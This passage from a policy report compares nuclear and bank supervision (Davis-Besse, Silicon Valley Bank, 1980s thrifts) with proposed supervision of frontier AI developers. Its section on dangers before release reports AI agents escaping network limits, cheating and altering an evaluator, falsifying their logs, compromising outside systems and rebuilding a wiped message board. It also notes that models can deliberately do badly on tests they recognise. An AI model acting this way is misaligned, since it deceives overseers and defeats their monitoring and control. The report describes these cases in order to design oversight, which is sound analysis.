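The NRC put the added chance of core damage over seven weeks at 1 in 200,000, though scaling down the yearly figure gives a chance nearer 1 in 140,000. Officials considered the risk acceptable because it was temporary. But the NRC's estimate was ten times the limit of 1 in 2 million suggested in its guidance on relaxing technical requirements. The estimate also left out corrosion. The NRC later put the added chance of core damage at 6 in 1,000 over a year, as Weerakkody notes in *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault*. That is more than 100 times the yearly figure from 2001.

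### Why the NRC waited

The NRC's Inspector General reported in December 2002 that a wish to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had largely driven the decision, and that the agency seemed to require "absolute proof" of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Meserve (2003), the NRC's chairman, rejected most of this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that safety had come first and that the August request had always allowed owners to justify a later date. The nozzle cracks turned out to be about as bad as the staff had predicted. Nobody at the NRC had known about the hole, so Meserve dismissed criticism based on it as "Monday-morning quarterbacking".

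GAO could not settle the argument about cost. The NRC had kept no record of the meeting where it made the decision, and it took a year to send FirstEnergy its reasons. Meserve accepted that it should have documented them sooner.

In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision*, Long (2003), an NRC risk analyst, describes a meeting at which a manager asked for a show of hands on whether to issue the order. The technical reviewers were in favor, but the managers, who outnumbered them, were against. Everyone then agreed on the narrower point that a nozzle was unlikely to break off before 16 February. Meserve cited this as unanimous agreement that there was no significant safety concern. Long, who had raised a hand with the others, denies agreeing to that.

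Long also thought the risk calculation illogical, because the danger existed before 31 December. If the NRC had applied the same test to the 150 days between its August request and that deadline, the result would have ruled out waiting even until December. The test was also very lenient. Long inferred that the NRC would tolerate a core-damage risk of at least 1 in 10,000 a year. If two of the country's 69 reactors of this general type lost a nozzle every year, the average risk would be 2/69 × 1/370, or about 1 in 12,800, and the NRC would still have had no grounds to act. Yet its regulations require an "extremely low probability" of such a rupture.

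Long's objection to the standard of proof is harder to answer. Managers presumed that the plant complied with the ban on leaks from the reactor vessel until someone found a leak, but nobody could find one without the inspection that the order would have required. Meserve replied that the draft order rested on a different legal basis, which did not require proof of a leak. That may be correct in law, but the official who would have issued the order told the Inspector General that it lacked a regulatory basis and that nobody had ever intended to issue it. The commissioners said that no senior colleague remembered hearing such doubts.

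The seven weeks probably mattered less than the three years before them. Acid had been corroding the vessel head for at least four years, so a shutdown in December would have revealed much the same hole. A specialist who investigated the rust in 2000 might have saved most of the vessel head and much of the $640 million that the two-year shutdown cost FirstEnergy. The company also paid more than $5 million in NRC fines and $28 million to settle with the Department of Justice, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*.

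### Silicon Valley Bank, 2021 to 2023

SVB took deposits from technology companies and start-ups and quadrupled in size in a few years. It put much of the money into long-term bonds that the US government had issued or backed. These bonds carry almost no risk of default, but they lose value when interest rates rise, because new bonds then pay more.

Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, uses Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) as the main case in his 2026 paper, *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* Tarullo reports that SVB's securities had an average duration of 6.2 years, so they lost roughly 6.2% of their value for each percentage point that interest rates rose. A three-point rise would cut the value of $100 billion of bonds by nearly $19 billion. At the end of 2022, SVB reported $15 billion of owners' equity, but with its bonds valued at market prices, the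 figure was minus $3 billion.

A bank can survive such losses if its depositors keep their money there and accept low interest, but SVB's depositors were unlikely to do so. About 94% of its deposits were above the limit for government insurance, compared with about 45% across the industry. Most depositors were in the same line of business, and many were already withdrawing cash in 2022 because investors had stopped funding start-ups.

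| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | SVB had more than $100 billion of assets | Moved it from the team for regional banks to the team for large ones |
| November 2021 | Its plans and stress tests for a cash shortage were weak | Issued six findings |
| May 2022 | Its board oversight, risk management and internal audit were weak | Issued three more findings |
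| July 2022 | It held too little cash to pass its own 30-day stress test | Took no action |
| August 2022 | Its governance was deficient | Lowered its rating and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement measure |
| November 2022 | Its model of interest-rate risk was unreliable | Issued a finding and planned another downgrade |

The new team did not issue its first full set of ratings until August 2022, about 18 months after taking over. In July, supervisors had apparently accepted SVB's argument that its cash shortfall was merely "operational". The bank dropped its protection against rising rates and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. When its models gave bad results, it changed their assumptions. Tarullo considers this the clearest case in which supervisors should have acted quickly and firmly.

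Supervisors could have ordered SVB to hold more cash, limit its growth or raise capital while investors were willing to provide it. The memorandum was still unfinished on 8 March 2023, when SVB announced that it had sold $24 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day. That evening the bank told regulators to expect another $100 billion of withdrawals in the morning, and the regulators closed it on 10 March.

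The Federal Reserve Board (2023) published a review of its own work seven weeks later. The review blamed SVB's managers first, but also found that supervisors had underestimated the bank's weaknesses and done too little about the ones they found. SVB had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. The run came 16 months after the findings on the bank's planning for a cash shortage.

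### What the two delays had in common

In both cases, supervisors were reassured by the firm's compliance with a rule. Davis-Besse's leak was below the legal limit. SVB's capital ratios were well above the minimum because it did not have to deduct losses on bonds it had not sold. The Fed's Inspector General found that supervisors took comfort from the bonds' safety and overlooked how little cash they would raise at higher interest rates. Judgment should add most to rules in situations like these, but the supervisors used the rules as a reason not to look further.

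A high burden of proof also slowed both agencies. Its importance at the NRC is disputed, but the agency's history supports the Inspector General's view that it mattered. By 2004 the NRC had issued only one order to shut an operating plant, in 1987, after it found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The law required much less proof from the Fed, which could act against "unsafe or unsound" practices at SVB without showing that the bank had broken a specific rule. But staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure in the preceding years to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

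The evidence that supervisors held back to spare the firm expense is weaker. The Inspector General's conclusion about FirstEnergy remains contested. At SVB, staff mentioned pressure to reduce the burden on banks generally, but no published document shows that supervisors spared SVB a particular expense.

Slow consensus-building could explain the delay at SVB, but not at Davis-Besse. Michael Hsu, who until February 2025 ran the agency that supervises national banks, argues in an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that American and European supervisors set up many committees after 2008 to make their decisions more consistent, and became slower as a result. That may be why a downgrade took so long, though Tarullo could not tell from the reports whether SVB's own supervisors were too patient or their superiors asked for too much review. The NRC, by contrast, dropped its order within days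 of FirstEnergy's offer. Its problem was that knowledge of the rust never reached anyone who could interpret it.

SVB could leave findings open for months without any automatic consequence. The NRC did set a deadline, but chose the date to suit the plants' schedules and the small number of inspection contractors. Its staff then struggled to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. A supervisor who has to defend a deadline will have this problem with any date. The August request had sensibly left it to the owners to justify any delay, and the NRC would have done better to hold FirstEnergy to that.

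### Faster supervision or narrower supervision

GAO wanted the NRC to write down how it decides whether to shut a plant, including what evidence it needs and how much weight each factor carries. The NRC objected that it already had enough guidance. It later responded to GAO's recommendations by writing two sets of instructions, one on urgent safety questions and one on issuing safety orders. Such guidance limits officials' discretion, but it can also make them more willing to act, because they no longer have to work out a justification under pressure.

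Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review as its vice chair for supervision, wanted bank supervisors to act sooner and with less certainty. Hsu would give them more autonomy, and says fear of mistakes drives them towards checklists. Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, draws a different lesson. In principles published in November 2025, the Fed told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not let procedures and paperwork distract them.

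The SVB case partly supports this view. Tarullo finds that the bank's supervisors looked almost entirely at how it managed the risk of a cash shortage, and hardly at how large that shortage might be. Examiners might have looked more closely at SVB's bonds if they had spent less time on the quality of its planning documents.

In October 2025 two other federal bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed a remedy that goes further than that diagnosis. It would limit formal findings mostly to breaches of law and to practices that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. Supervisors could have met this test for SVB's bonds in late 2022. Meeting it would have been harder in November 2021, when interest rates were near zero, the bank was profitable and the visible weaknesses were in its planning. The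 proposal would make findings harder to justify early on, when problems are easiest to fix.

The Fed also relaxed its ratings for large banks in November 2025. It grades them on capital, liquidity and governance. Previously, a bank with a "deficient" grade in any of the three lost its "well managed" status, which it needs for some kinds of expansion. A bank can now keep that status with one deficient grade, unless that grade is the lowest available. SVB's parent company lost the status in August 2022 because of its governance alone, and would have kept it under the new system. The argument for the change is that a bank with ample capital and cash is sound even if its governance is poor. SVB appeared to have ample capital and cash until seven months before it failed.

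The Fed is cutting its supervision staff by 30%. Regulators have proposed tightening one relevant rule. A draft from March 2026 would make more banks count some unrealised bond losses in their capital. That would help with a bank in SVB's position, though probably not with one that fails for a different reason.

Tarullo agrees with neither camp entirely. In Tarullo's view, capital and liquidity rules already reflect how much risk society will accept in return for more lending, and supervisors should stop banks from undermining that choice. Early international rules, for example, required no capital against credit lines of up to a year, so banks offered many that lasted just under a year. A supervisor should respond by restoring the protection the rule was meant to give. But supervisors should not use their discretion to demand more safety than the rules intended, or dictate how a bank organises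 its committees. By this standard, supervisors should have acted on SVB's bonds, because losses on them had wiped out the cushion that the capital rules were meant to guarantee.

Tarullo doubts that supervisors can reliably act on warnings in time. The failings at SVB and two other banks that collapsed that spring lasted for years, under agency heads appointed by presidents of both parties. Senior officials cannot easily see whether an examiner's judgment is good, so they standardise the work, which discourages examiners from using judgment at all. Tarullo acknowledges that reports on failed banks leave out the failures that supervisors prevented. Broader studies mostly suggest that supervision makes banks safer.

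Tarullo expects modest reforms to help only a little. He thinks artificial intelligence may be the best long-term hope, since it could examine far more of a bank's records than a human team. Artificial intelligence might well have connected SVB's bonds with its deposits earlier. But supervisors had seen the bank fail its own stress test in July 2022, and software would not have made them reject the bank's excuse for failing.

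## Whether frontier AI developers can be supervised in the same way

Supervisors acted too late at Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank even though they had clear legal powers and long experience of reactors and banks. An AI supervisor would begin without comparable experience and, in the United States, without most of those powers. Wills argues that governments should still supervise frontier AI developers, partly because governments know so little about the technology.

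### Information first, detailed rules later

Wills begins by arguing that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule written for one generation of models may not fit the next. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill covering models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the governor vetoed it that September. In the same month, as Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding by working through each question at length, and the bill would almost certainly not have covered it.

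Governments also know much less about AI than the companies that build it, so Wills wants officials to learn what happens inside the companies before writing detailed rules. The possible harm is immense, but Wills considers the gravest risks speculative for now. Strict rules today might block useful work to prevent a danger that never appears. Supervisors could instead watch for the danger and intervene only if they saw signs of it.

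Close supervision of frontier AI developers is practical because there are few of them. Michael Bennett's *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* counts three to six in the United States, compared with eight banking groups under the Federal Reserve's fullest supervision and 54 nuclear power plants.

These premises support giving officials discretion and rights to information early, then adding rules later. In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills goes further and claims that no other form of regulation can reduce the risks without stifling innovation. This claim is much harder to establish because it depends on how well every alternative would work.

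An official who knows too little to write a good rule may also know too little to recognise a bad safety assessment. Schuett and colleagues, who make a similar proposal, assume that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at prescribing them, and they accept that more detailed rules might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong. The assumption is plausible, since an assessor can question the people who did the work and compare one company with another. But FAA engineers did not understand MCAS from Boeing's documents, even though they knew far more about aircraft than most officials know about AI.

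### Constant attention to one company

Bennett adds to Wills's model the requirements that supervisors receive information continuously and that a team of them study each large company for years. Supervisors would keep a constant light check through frequent reports and automated data feeds, and occasionally examine particular subjects in depth. The team would learn how the company's systems fit together, how its managers think about risk and whom to ask when something looks odd.

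Judgment-based supervision is expensive, and Bennett asks why governments pay for it in banking and nuclear power but hardly anywhere else. Bennett answers that firms in these industries are complex, can game predictable reports and can become dangerous between scheduled inspections. The harm is also large enough, and the firms few enough, to justify the cost. But Bennett concedes that governments may have adopted the model for political reasons, such as public fear of nuclear accidents, so its existence doesn't prove that it is worth the money.

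Bennett considers finance the closer precedent for AI. An AI company changes as constantly as a bank, and its supervisors could likewise do most of their work from their own offices, because most of the evidence is digital. They would need to be on site mainly to test a model with full access to its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Testing there would mean they never had to take a copy of the weights away.

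Bennett is probably right about where supervisors should be placed. But nuclear power is a more useful precedent for what they should worry about than Bennett suggests, because some AI developers now have to contain systems that act on their own.

### Dangers before release

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got past restrictions on their network access. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) summarises a United Nations scientific panel's account of the incident. The agents exchanged messages between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI wiped the agents' message board and restarted the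 tests, they built another within days.

OpenAI's engineers had full access and noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but they did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. Davis-Besse's staff and inspectors likewise saw rust in the filters without recognising that a hole was forming. These cases should lower expectations of what a supervisor could catch. An outsider would have done better than OpenAI's engineers only by asking about the traffic and knowing how to interpret the answer.

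A check before release would have come too late, because the harm happened during training and testing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs and wants regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, with compulsory technical testing. Such testing could catch a model that helps customers build weapons, but it would do little about a company's own use of a model it never sells, unless the law also applied to internal use. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), the European Union's AI Act places some duties on developers before release but largely leaves out tools they build only for themselves.

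Wills wants supervisors to learn about new capabilities before a company announces them and to monitor how the company uses its own AI. Bennett worries most about a company using its best model for AI research, where a flawed model could make its successors less safe, escape the company's control or be stolen. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to dangers that testing a model would never reveal. A company might protect a valuable algorithm poorly, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly drop an internal safeguard.

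### What a supervisor could measure

Bank and nuclear supervisors start from established figures. An AI supervisor in 2026 has results from tests of dangerous capabilities, reports from testers who tried to break a model's safeguards, companies' own risk assessments and a short record of incidents. Each describes particular models under particular conditions.

| | Bank | Nuclear plant | Frontier AI developer |
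|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Capital and cash, from audited accounts | Equipment, checked against a licensed design | Tests of particular models |
| Estimate of a disaster | Losses in a stress test | Yearly chance of core damage | No agreed method |
| Warnings from outsiders | Bond prices, withdrawals | Faults at similar plants | Few, since outsiders rarely see internal models |
| Pace of change | Years for lending, days for a run | Mostly slow, over decades | Weeks to a few quarters |
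| Help if prevention fails | Central bank loans, deposit insurance | Backup cooling, containment building | No general equivalent |

Mehta argues that AI regulators should borrow from banking, but also supplies several of these contrasts. A bank's accounts have to balance, so an examiner can check one figure against another, but no similar rule links measures of AI capability. A central bank also can't rescue the world from a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) once it has spread. Test results are less reliable than a pump reading, because researchers have shown that models can deliberately do badly on tests they recognise.

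Mehta proposes three measures to fill the gap. One estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. Suppose a model has 100 units of training compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.01 because the company keeps it isolated. Its score is 0.8. If the company connects it to many other systems and its reach rises to 0.5, the score becomes 40, fifty times as high, although the model hasn't changed. Mehta would therefore set a minimum value for reach for highly capable models, even isolated ones. The OpenAI incident strongly supports this, since those agents were supposed to be contained.

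Another measure is the number of hours experts have spent attacking a model, weighted by the experts' independence and access. Mehta's provisional weights are 1 for full access and 0.2 for ordinary outside use of the model. If the company's own testers count as half independent, the figures are as follows.

| Who spends 1,000 hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own testers, full access | 0.5 | 1.0 | 500 |
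| Outside testers, ordinary use only | 1.0 | 0.2 | 200 |
| Outside testers, full access | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1,000 |

The third measure scores how consistently a model behaves safely under pressure. Mehta would require more testing, tighter network isolation or slower deployment for models with worse figures.

These figures could help a supervisor decide where to look, but they are far less reliable than a capital ratio. A thousand hours of testing may find nothing because the model is safe or because the testers were poor. Companies could also choose flattering values for autonomy and reach. Mehta borrows a remedy from banking, where international standards stop a bank's own risk model from cutting its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard calculation. An AI company would similarly publish its own score beside one from a standard table. Mehta accepts that critics may call the measures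 "estimates layered on estimates" that give false assurance, and wants to test them in pilot exercises first.

Measures used in the older industries have also been falsely reassuring. Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital ratios were well above the minimum when it failed, and the NRC's estimate of the danger at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant rose more than a hundredfold once it included corrosion. An AI supervisor would have weaker measures than bank and nuclear supervisors do, so it would have more reason to examine the underlying risks directly.

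### What a supervisor would ask for

A supervisor of AI companies could ask them much the same questions that bank and nuclear supervisors already ask. Wills and Bennett between them list most of the evidence the supervisor would need.

| Evidence | Questions | Possible order |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for a large training run | What does the company expect the model to do, and what would make it stop? | Delay the run until the company has assessed the risks |
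| Full test results, and a version of the model without its usual refusals | Could the model tell that it was being tested? Can the supervisor repeat a surprising result? | Repeat the tests, or delay release |
| Logs of agents' actions and written reasoning during internal use | Did a separate system record them? What did staff do about each alert? | Cut network access or limit internal use |
| Release meetings and interviews with staff | Who objected, and why did managers go ahead? | Answer the objection in writing, or change who decides |
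| Security records for weights and secret algorithms | Who can copy them, and who would notice? | Restrict access until the company fixes the weakness |
| Reports of misuse after release | Does the same trick work on other companies' models? | Modify the model, limit who can use it or withdraw it |

The question of who recorded the logs has no close parallel in the older industries. In the OpenAI incident, the agents altered the program that scored them and falsified records of their own activity. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that the system monitoring an agent should produce the record of what the agent did. A supervisor would also have to check whether the agent could access that system.

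Bennett would first review how the company manages risk, then examine the risk itself more deeply if something looked wrong, for instance by repeating a test that gave a surprising result. This saves effort, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors missed the size of its risk while they studied its planning. An AI supervisor should therefore run some tests of its own even at a company whose procedures look good.

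A right to information would be useful even before supervisors had any power to stop a project. Wills suggests that they could begin by helping to spread good safety practices among developers. Before a new capability became widely available, they could also arrange for preparations at institutions that the public depends on. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

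Supervisors could act earlier, at the training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that companies first notify the government of large runs. As risks grew, regulators could ask for a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, as they do for nuclear plants, and might eventually require approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a short, published list of actions that a supervisor could halt. The list covers starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability and letting agents operate outside a sandbox, the enclosed environment meant to contain them.

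Some orders would work only before release, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A House bill described in Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. To use that power in time, the department would need to know what was happening inside the company, and a supervisor could provide that information.

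Wills also expects companies to cooperate because openness can earn them lighter oversight. The FSA made much the same bargain with RBS before the bank failed. A supervisor can reward openness more safely by making fewer routine requests than by examining the largest risks less often.

### Judgment without an agreed science

Experts do not agree on how to show that an advanced model is safe, so a supervisor's judgment might amount to guesswork. Bennett acknowledges the problem but thinks it favours flexible supervision over fixed rules, because a legislature that wrote rules today would also be guessing, and its guesses would stay in force longer. That reply works against detailed rules, but it is a weaker argument for letting officials halt a project worth billions of dollars.

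Without waiting for the science, a supervisor could still check whether a company had kept its own safety commitments, whether its logs were complete and whether anyone had answered an engineer's warning. In May 2026 it could have required OpenAI to explain the strange traffic before giving its agents more freedom. It could not certify that a model that had passed every test would behave well in new conditions, and it should not imply that it had done so. Orders to investigate, isolate or wait are therefore easier to justify than a declaration that a model is safe.

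### Secrets, discretion and a growing remit

Every person with access to a model gives thieves another way to steal it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names weights and training systems as valuable targets for attackers, including well-resourced states. If full-access tests take place on company premises, the government does not need its own copy of the weights. Supervisors would also rarely need the training algorithms, which are among a company's most sensitive secrets. Mehta would also leave weights, users' data and commercially sensitive details out of routine reports.

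Even with these limits, a supervisor's files would list weaknesses that companies had not yet fixed, perhaps at several companies, and an attacker could use the list without touching the weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that some risk of this kind is unavoidable. A government that could not secure such files should read them at the companies' offices too.

One legal objection to discretion is that companies should be able to know what the law requires and to challenge officials who exceed it. In Britain, bank supervisors must give written reasons for their decisions, and banks can appeal to a tribunal. These protections would be less useful to an AI company, because its model might be obsolete if a tribunal took six months to overturn a delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest stating in advance what evidence a stop requires. Under their proposal, a supervisor could impose only a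 short emergency stop, an independent body would decide on any extension, and there would be a fast appeal. They would also record and review decisions not to act, which would help the public as much as the companies.

The state could abuse the system. Mehta warns that a government might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force them to help intelligence agencies or punish a company that fell out of favour. A law could forbid using the information for anything other than supervision, and could expire unless the legislature renewed it. Neither measure would stop a determined government, but both would force it to break or change the law openly.

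The supervisor's remit may also expand. AI affects schools, medicine and employment, and interest groups in each field would have reason to lobby a single powerful regulator to restrict tools that compete with them. Wills would confine supervision to the most serious risks at the companies building the most capable systems. Bennett adds that complaints about privacy or discrimination will end up with the supervisor unless another body handles them. Even with these limits, the remit may grow, as it did in banking, where Parliament gave the PRA an objective to promote growth ten years after it opened.

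### Keeping pace without stopping work

Overzealous supervisors could hold up valuable research, including research on safety. Wills proposes starting with information and advice and imposing delays only for serious risks. Any supervisor would still face a trade-off, because requiring stronger evidence before intervening means interrupting fewer safe projects but missing more dangerous ones. Some mistaken interventions do less harm than others, though. Cutting an agent's network access for a week is much less disruptive than cancelling a release, so a supervisor can reasonably do it on less evidence.

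AI companies may develop models faster than a supervisor can review them. Suppose a company produces a new model every three months and one team needs four months to review each. In two years the company produces eight models and the team finishes at most six reviews. If the supervisor held its main review only every two years, as the PRA now plans to do, it would have eight new models to review at once.

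Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They are concerned about "review debt", the unresolved questions about one model that a company carries into the next, but they do not think checking must be faster than building. Each company would commit in advance to what it must finish before taking the next major step. For example, if the review of one model found that its agents could falsify their logs, the company would have to resolve that problem before giving a stronger model the same access. Companies would have an incentive to define a finished review narrowly, so the supervisor would have to control the definition.

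A rule can pause AI development only if somebody enforces it, and a company that stops alone may fall behind rivals at home and abroad. National supervisors can treat all the companies in their own country alike, but they need a foreign government's agreement to inspect competitors there.

### Disclosure duties and licensed private bodies

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want regulation to target companies, but they do not commit to supervision. They think some compulsory disclosure is justified and leave open whether governments should go further, with nuclear-style oversight as the most extensive option. Their approach would improve one part of Wills's plan. Wills would forbid companies to train models above a set amount of computing power unless they accepted supervision, so a company that built only small but capable models could avoid supervision. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law instead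 covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They acknowledge that it would still miss a small company that copied a dangerous capability cheaply.

A covered company would report at regular intervals on new capabilities, dangerous behaviour and the precautions it had taken, and would report major decisions in between. Congress has a related bill before it, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. The bill would set duties based on a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

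Others favor "regulatory markets", which Hadfield (2026) discusses in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The government would set the results it wants and license private regulators, and AI companies would buy oversight from one of them. Supporters expect private regulators to hire faster than a government agency, adopt new technology sooner and depend less on annual budgets. Competition could also push them to find cheaper and better methods.

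It could equally push them to be lenient, since a company would have reason to choose the regulator least likely to delay it. To detect this, the government would have to check the private regulators' work, which would require much of the expertise it had hoped to avoid hiring. Mehta suggests combining the two models, with private regulators sending standard reports to a public body that looks for dangers that appear at several companies.

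Disclosure is easier to introduce than either kind of regulator, and it would give a future supervisor regular returns like those the PRA's staff start from. But companies decide how to describe what they disclose, and a written report gives readers no way to ask follow-up questions. If a disclosure revealed a serious danger, someone would still need the legal power to make the company wait.

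## How many supervisors, with what skills and pay

The power to make a company wait does little good if a supervisor has too few staff to know when to use it. In 1983, an American bank regulator unintentionally lost nearly all its supervisors in one region while its rules and powers stayed the same, which helped economists measure how much staffing matters in banking.

### Two supervisors for almost 500 lenders

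Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and mostly financed homes. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned instead of moving. Only two of the 11 who stayed were field supervisors, and they had almost 500 thrifts to supervise. Regulators later considered three thrifts per supervisor a normal maximum. The shortage lasted at least two years, partly because the government was trying to shrink its workforce.

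Kandrac and Schlusche compared the region's 170 or so federally chartered thrifts with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the move. All followed the same federal rules. Congress had recently allowed thrifts to invest more in riskier property, such as construction projects and offices. On average, the share of these investments rose 3.5 to 5 percentage points more in the understaffed region than elsewhere, and the gap had passed 7 points by the end of 1985. The region's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% more.

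These thrifts' reported capital rose slightly compared with that of other thrifts, but they had padded it with accounting items such as goodwill and postponed losses. Without those items, it fell by about 1% of assets. A regulator who looked only at capital ratios might therefore have thought the thrifts were becoming safer.

The missing supervisors very likely caused the thrifts' extra risk-taking. Oil prices were falling in these years, and parts of the region depended on oil, but thrifts also took more risk in Arkansas than in neighbouring Missouri, although both states produced little oil. Comparable commercial banks in the region, which had a different supervisor, did not take more risk. The thrifts' risk-taking stopped rising in early 1986, when the other 11 regions lent the region 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks.

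The study's estimate of the cost is less certain. Kandrac and Schlusche attribute 24 additional failures to the shortage and estimate that these cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion. They measured how much each kind of risk raised the odds of failure in other regions, then applied the result to this one. Twenty-four is about 5% of almost 500 thrifts, so the figure seems to include the state-chartered thrifts that the main comparison left out. The region also lost nearly all its supervisors at once, so its experience can't show what happens when a regulator cuts a team from 20 people to 15.

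### Banks that get twice the attention

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) comes closer to answering that question. The Federal Reserve supervises banks through 12 districts whose boundaries date from 1913. A medium-sized bank may be one of the largest in its district, while a similar bank in another district ranks far below several much larger ones. Supervisors pay most attention to the largest banks in their own district. The paper matches each of these top-ranked banks with two similar but lower-ranked banks in other districts. In the years with data on supervisors' time, the top-ranked banks received about twice as many hours.

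Between 1991 and 2014, the share of troubled loans was about a quarter lower at the banks that received more attention from supervisors, and their earnings fluctuated about 40% less. The difference was greatest in downturns, when a failure would do the most damage. These banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that 20% more supervisory hours are associated with a 9% to 10% fall in the volatility of earnings, which protects a bank about as much as raising its capital ratio by 1.5 to 2 percentage points.

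This evidence is weaker than the thrift study's because nobody added or removed supervisors. Banks near the top of a district may differ from their matches in ways the study didn't account for, and some of the differences it found are only marginally significant. The study also excludes the very largest banks because no similar bank received less attention, which makes it less useful for planning the supervision of a handful of very large AI companies. The data include the hours supervisors worked but not how good the supervisors were.

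Supervisors' distance from the banks they oversee also seems to matter. A study summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks’ Risk Taking?* (2017) found that banks borrowed more relative to their capital after a nearby supervisory office closed, especially if the closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. Supervisors who visit less often probably learn less about what the accounts leave out. A supervisor of AI companies who works mainly from remote records should still plan regular visits.

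These studies do not show how many people an AI supervisor needs. They compare hundreds of firms and count bad loans, which are common. No economist could make a similar comparison with six AI companies and disasters that may never have happened before. Bank supervisors also knew what a bad loan looked like. If AI supervisors cannot recognise a dangerous model, doubling their hours might achieve very little.

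### How the New York Fed builds a team

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had about 675 supervision staff at the end of 2014, and supervised about a dozen of the country's most important financial firms. According to *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017), each firm had its own team of 8 to 21 people (12 on average), and another 2 to 18 risk specialists (9 on average) also worked on it. A typical firm therefore had about 21 full-time supervisors from the New York Fed alone.

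An AI supervisor could divide the work in a similar way.

| Role at the New York Fed | What they examine at a bank | Possible equivalent at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Head of team and deputy | Decisions of the board and senior managers | The same |
| Financial analysts | Earnings, capital and cash | Computing budgets and plans for training runs |
| Business line specialists | How each main business makes money | Planned releases and the company's own use of its models |
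| Corporate function specialists | Governance, pay and progress on earlier findings | Who approves a release, and progress on earlier findings |
| Risk specialists | Loans, cash, trading, operations and financial models | Dangerous capabilities, security and monitoring of agents |

Many of these jobs require interviewing skill as much as technical expertise. Supervisors ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision and what analysis they did first. Supervisors often ask several people the same question, because inconsistent answers can reveal a problem.

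The teams spent about 60% of their time on regular monitoring and other routine work, 16% on horizontal reviews, 13% on examinations of a single firm, and 11% on closer monitoring of particular concerns. A separate group of 28 analysts compared revenue, earnings and capital across firms, including some outside New York. Staff who did the same job on different teams met weekly, so an analyst who saw something odd at one bank could ask whether others had seen it elsewhere.

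The figure of 21 understates how many officials watch a large bank, because the New York Fed relies as far as it can on other agencies' examinations of the bank's subsidiaries. An AI supervisor would have no such agencies to rely on at first, so it might need larger teams to know a company as well.

### Specialists, shared staff and contractors

Before 2011, the New York Fed sent its risk specialists from bank to bank for separate projects. After the financial crisis, it assigned many of them to a single bank each for long periods. The share who spent at least two-thirds of their time on one firm rose from under 5% to over 30%. Eisenbach and colleagues do not assess whether this improved supervision. But a supervisor might want specialists close by to interpret what inspectors find. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, resident inspectors saw rust without knowing what it meant.

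A supervisor can also rely too heavily on specialists. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, Michael Hsu argues that specialists lobby for their own subjects when a supervisor plans its year, so most priorities carry over from the last plan. Hsu would mix specialists with people who learn new subjects quickly. That mix suits AI especially well, because an expert in today's tests may be out of date within a year or two.

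A supervisor can send shared staff wherever problems arise. The 250 people who came to help the thrift regulator in 1986 had no special knowledge of the region's lenders, yet risk stopped rising when they arrived. This is a reason to keep some specialists in a central pool instead of assigning everyone to a company. An AI supervisor would find it harder to borrow that many people in an emergency because it would have no other regional offices to ask.

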